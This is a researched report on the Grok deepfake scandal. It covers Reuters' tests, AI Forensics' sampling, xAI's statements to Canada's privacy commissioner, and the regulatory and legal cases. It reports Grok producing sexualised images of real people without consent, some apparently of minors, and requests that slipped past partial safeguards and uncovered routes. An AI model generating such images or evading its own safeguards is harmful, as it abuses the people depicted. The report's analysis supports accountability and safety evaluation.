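The paywall alone would lower the proportion of pictures showing minimal attire only if subscribers asked for such pictures less often than other users did. It could explain the whole drop only if fewer than 10 percent of subscribers' pictures in December showed minimal attire, compared with about 65 percent of other users' pictures. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely, so the block probably caused part of the drop. Some subscribers may also have changed what they asked for after the scandal became news.

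According to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026), the British prime minister's office objected that the paywall had turned unlawful pictures into "a premium service", but also said the change proved X could move quickly if it wanted to.

The remaining share, just under 10 percent, is not a miss rate either, because it can include pictures of invented adults and of people who wanted the edit. Bouchaud found that 97.5 percent of users who mentioned @Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post, which suggests that few were editing their own photos. But that figure covers every kind of request to Grok, including ordinary questions.

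### What Reuters found after the January block

After X's announcement on 14 January, the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok, and Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development". Ofcom was referring to the Grok account on X, where AI Forensics had also found a large improvement.

On the same day, Reuters began testing the Grok chatbot, which xAI says it had by then brought under the same block. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* carries the full Reuters report. Six men and three women in the United States and Britain submitted photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They did this on 14–16 January and again on 27–28 January.

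In the first round, Grok produced a sexualised picture in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In the second round, Grok did so in 29 of 43 attempts.

The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was random. It could easily be chance. The two rounds together give 74 pictures in 98 attempts, or 75.5 percent. If that was the true rate both times, the standard error of the difference between the rounds is:

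√[0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)] ≈ 0.088

The observed difference was 0.144, or about 1.64 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 10 percent of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.10). Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to treat a difference as real. The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent, but at least one reporter made several requests about the same colleague, so the evidence for an improvement is even weaker.

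In the second round of Reuters' tests, Grok produced 29 pictures from 43 attempts, so the true rate for requests like these was probably between 52 and 80 percent. Even at 52 percent, Grok would still have been producing about half of the pictures requested, two weeks after xAI says it had applied the block to every route.

Grok failed to produce the requested kind of picture 24 times across the two rounds, but called the request inappropriate only seven times. At other times it did not reply, gave a generic error message, or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Drawing somebody else protects the person in the photo, but the reporters couldn't tell whether Grok did this because of a safeguard or a malfunction.

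Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. The tests therefore show how Grok handled provocative clothing and poses, which had caused most of the outcry, but not how often it would fail to block nudity.

### The standalone service

The New York Times reported that the January restrictions didn't extend to Grok's standalone app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. But xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had applied its block there on 14 January. The block may have been in place but caught few requests, or it may have covered only some of the service's functions. The repair depends on which happened, because extending a working block to another part of the service can be quick, while a block that misses most requests needs better detection or a broader rule.

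Later that month, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 mostly sexual Grok conversations. They also included deepfakes of political figures and pictures of people AI Forensics suspected were minors. It reported these to French regulators and to Point de Contact, which handles reports of illegal content. The pictures of suspected minors are strong evidence that the safeguards were failing, since xAI prohibited sexualising children throughout.

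The sample can't show how common any of this was. Other people can see a picture made in the standalone service only if the user shares a link to it, so the conversations AI Forensics could examine were probably not typical. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes made with the standalone service.

In March, xAI stopped non-paying users from making pictures and videos in the service's Imagine tab. They could still make a limited number in the Chat tab. No published test seems to have compared the standalone service before and after this change.

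In June, WIRED reported that Grok.com was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. X and xAI did not answer questions about the material but removed it shortly afterwards, according to IBTimes UK. X also took down posts that linked to it because they broke its rules. Two months earlier, after a similar report by NBC, X's safety team had said that the company prohibited people from using its tools to undress real people.

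WIRED's findings are stronger evidence about removal than about generation. They show that the company's own searches had missed material that journalists could find. But a picture still online in June could date from before the latest restrictions, so its presence doesn't prove that Grok would have made it again. An operator that blocks new pictures still has to find and delete the old ones.

The UK restrictions that Ofcom reported in October were meant to keep children away from pornography. The company blocked pornographic pictures and stopped companion chatbots such as "Ani" from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom gave no miss rate for any of these restrictions and said it would continue to monitor them.

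### What xAI told the Canadian regulator

Canada's privacy commissioner opened his investigation on 15 January and published his findings on 11 June. He had powers to question X and xAI that journalists lacked, and his findings set out the companies' case in some detail.

Both companies said that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery had no place on their services, and that they had never intended Grok to produce sexualised deepfakes. They said "adversarial users" deliberately got around the safeguards in late December. They also argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate, and that the companies did not need the consent of the people shown. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had developed and hosted the tool and made it available as part of their business.

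xAI already had safeguards before the scandal. It filtered requests and outputs, in part with classifiers that looked for specific keywords, and compared files with databases of known child abuse images. After 28 December it refined its moderation classifiers. X revised its staff guidance and suspended users who repeatedly or seriously broke its rules, reporting some of them to the police.

By June, xAI had also improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of pictures of minors, and had updated its real-time monitoring. It was testing a system that would consider the context of a request. These measures went well beyond changing a few sentences in Grok's instructions.

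X told the commissioner in March that the initial measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner pointed out that X had not given the original total. If the total was the CCDH's estimate, which works out at about 270,000 sexualised pictures a day, around 135,000 a day would have remained. But X may have been counting something much smaller, such as pictures its moderators had confirmed as violations.

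X's figure also doesn't match the fall of more than 80 percent in AI Forensics' measure. Both can be right, because AI Forensics measured clothing in a sample of pictures from one account, while X counted violations of its own rules. xAI gave the commissioner no figures on how well its measures worked in the standalone service.

The regulator was also told that X had removed 126 posts by 6 March following reports from users in Canada. That count covers only posts that someone in Canada reported and X then identified as abusive. Many people never learn that someone has made such a picture of them, so reports are a poor substitute for testing.

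The companies had also underestimated the danger. In its privacy assessment, xAI acknowledged that people might use Grok to make sexual images for exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It relied on limiting requests from people who weren't logged in and on its ability to ban accounts that misused the service. Those measures might have been adequate against a few offenders, but they were poorly suited to a trend that spread to thousands of people, each of whom could do harm with one request.

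xAI had not assessed the @Grok account separately either, because it regarded the account as another way to reach an existing service. The commissioner thought the account needed its own assessment, since it posted its pictures publicly by default. A picture that stays in a private chat can still do harm, but a picture posted under the victim's own photo reaches her friends and strangers immediately.

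The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine on all the companies' products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies replied that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. They agreed to his other recommendations, including an annual independent audit with statistics on how well the safeguards work. They also promised quarterly reports with supporting evidence.

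The commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law and that the problem remained unresolved. The companies had added layers of safeguards, but the evidence he received didn't show that these were effective in "fully mitigating" the problem. That is a demanding standard, and he did not find that the new safeguards had failed.

### Policy, coverage and technical limits

Much of what happened in December reflects a permissive policy. In its written instructions, xAI told Grok to assume good intent and did not mention intimate pictures of real adults. AI Forensics found that plain requests worked, without users having to get around any safeguards. This conflicts with the companies' account of adversarial users, although some people probably evaded filters while many others simply asked. When the rules did not clearly prohibit a bikini edit of an adult, that edit is poor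 evidence that a filter failed.

The pictures of children are different because xAI's policy already prohibited sexualising children. Bouchaud examined the 2 percent of images that seemed to show someone aged 18 or younger and found 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire. Some images in that 2 percent showed children under five. Those 30 are only 0.15 percent of the 20,000 images sampled, but even one is too many, and Grok's filters did not stop them.

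Other failures came from incomplete coverage. The first paywall covered only the @Grok account, leaving the "Edit Image" button and the standalone service open. The rule against generating real people in bikinis applied only in countries where such pictures are illegal. X chose these limits, so pictures made through another route or in another country don't show how well the underlying filter worked.

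Grok's poor results in Reuters' second round of tests reflect its own design, policy or safeguards, not a limit that applied to every image service. The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused, so the technology of January 2026 could recognise these requests. The second round still comes closest to showing a technical limit, because it took place two weeks after xAI says it had extended its block to every route.

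The comparison does not show that xAI could have matched its rivals with a quick change. The other companies may have spent months training their models to refuse and improving their filters. The commissioner thought X and xAI could have launched a safer tool at comparable cost if they had included strong safeguards from the start, but that is a different task from repairing a released tool in a week.

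The comparison also leaves out harder requests. The reporters often said that the person had not consented, which made the right answer clear, but a harasser will usually not mention that. Reuters doesn't say how many requests it sent to the rival chatbots, and it didn't test how many legitimate edits they refused, so their miss rates and false-alarm rates are unknown.

The rivals' safeguards also have gaps. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that in tests by the Guardian, chatbots removed Muslim women's head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove a dress. The services often seemed to handle removing a hijab as a styling change. AI Forensics had already described such edits as image-based abuse in January. A better nudity detector would not stop these edits, so a company would first have to add them to its prohibited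 category.

Ofcom's investigation found that X had, in certain circumstances, shown age-restricted pornography to accounts that had not passed an age check. X made immediate changes after Ofcom raised the problem, and Ofcom was satisfied enough to set aside that part of its case for now. The age-check rule was unusually easy to enforce because the pictures were already labelled as pornography and X already knew which accounts had passed.

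### Where the official cases stand

Ofcom's investigation of X remains open. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator will now focus on whether X met its duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. Ofcom has made no finding on X's duties to protect children from pornography and could return to them. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

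British law covers the standalone service only in part. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), a chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. Grok can produce pornography, which may be why Ofcom could press for protections for children on the standalone service.

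The European Commission announced its own investigation of X on 26 January. It had already ordered the company to preserve internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. According to AI Forensics, in January the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, applied to X but not to Grok's own website and apps. The EU's newer ban under the AI Act covers general image services directly.

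In the United States, state officials have led the response. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop generating non-consensual explicit pictures, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent them. In November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits under their consumer protection laws against SpaceX, X and xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

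Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that the January paywall only made the abuse profitable. It also calls X's January statements about blocking edits of real people "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make such pictures in the standalone app and website. The state has yet to prove these allegations. The complaints rely heavily on investigations by news organisations, so they do not independently confirm the journalists' findings.

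SpaceXSI responds that explicit pictures of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such pictures or child sexual abuse material. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law and will have to prove how many there were.
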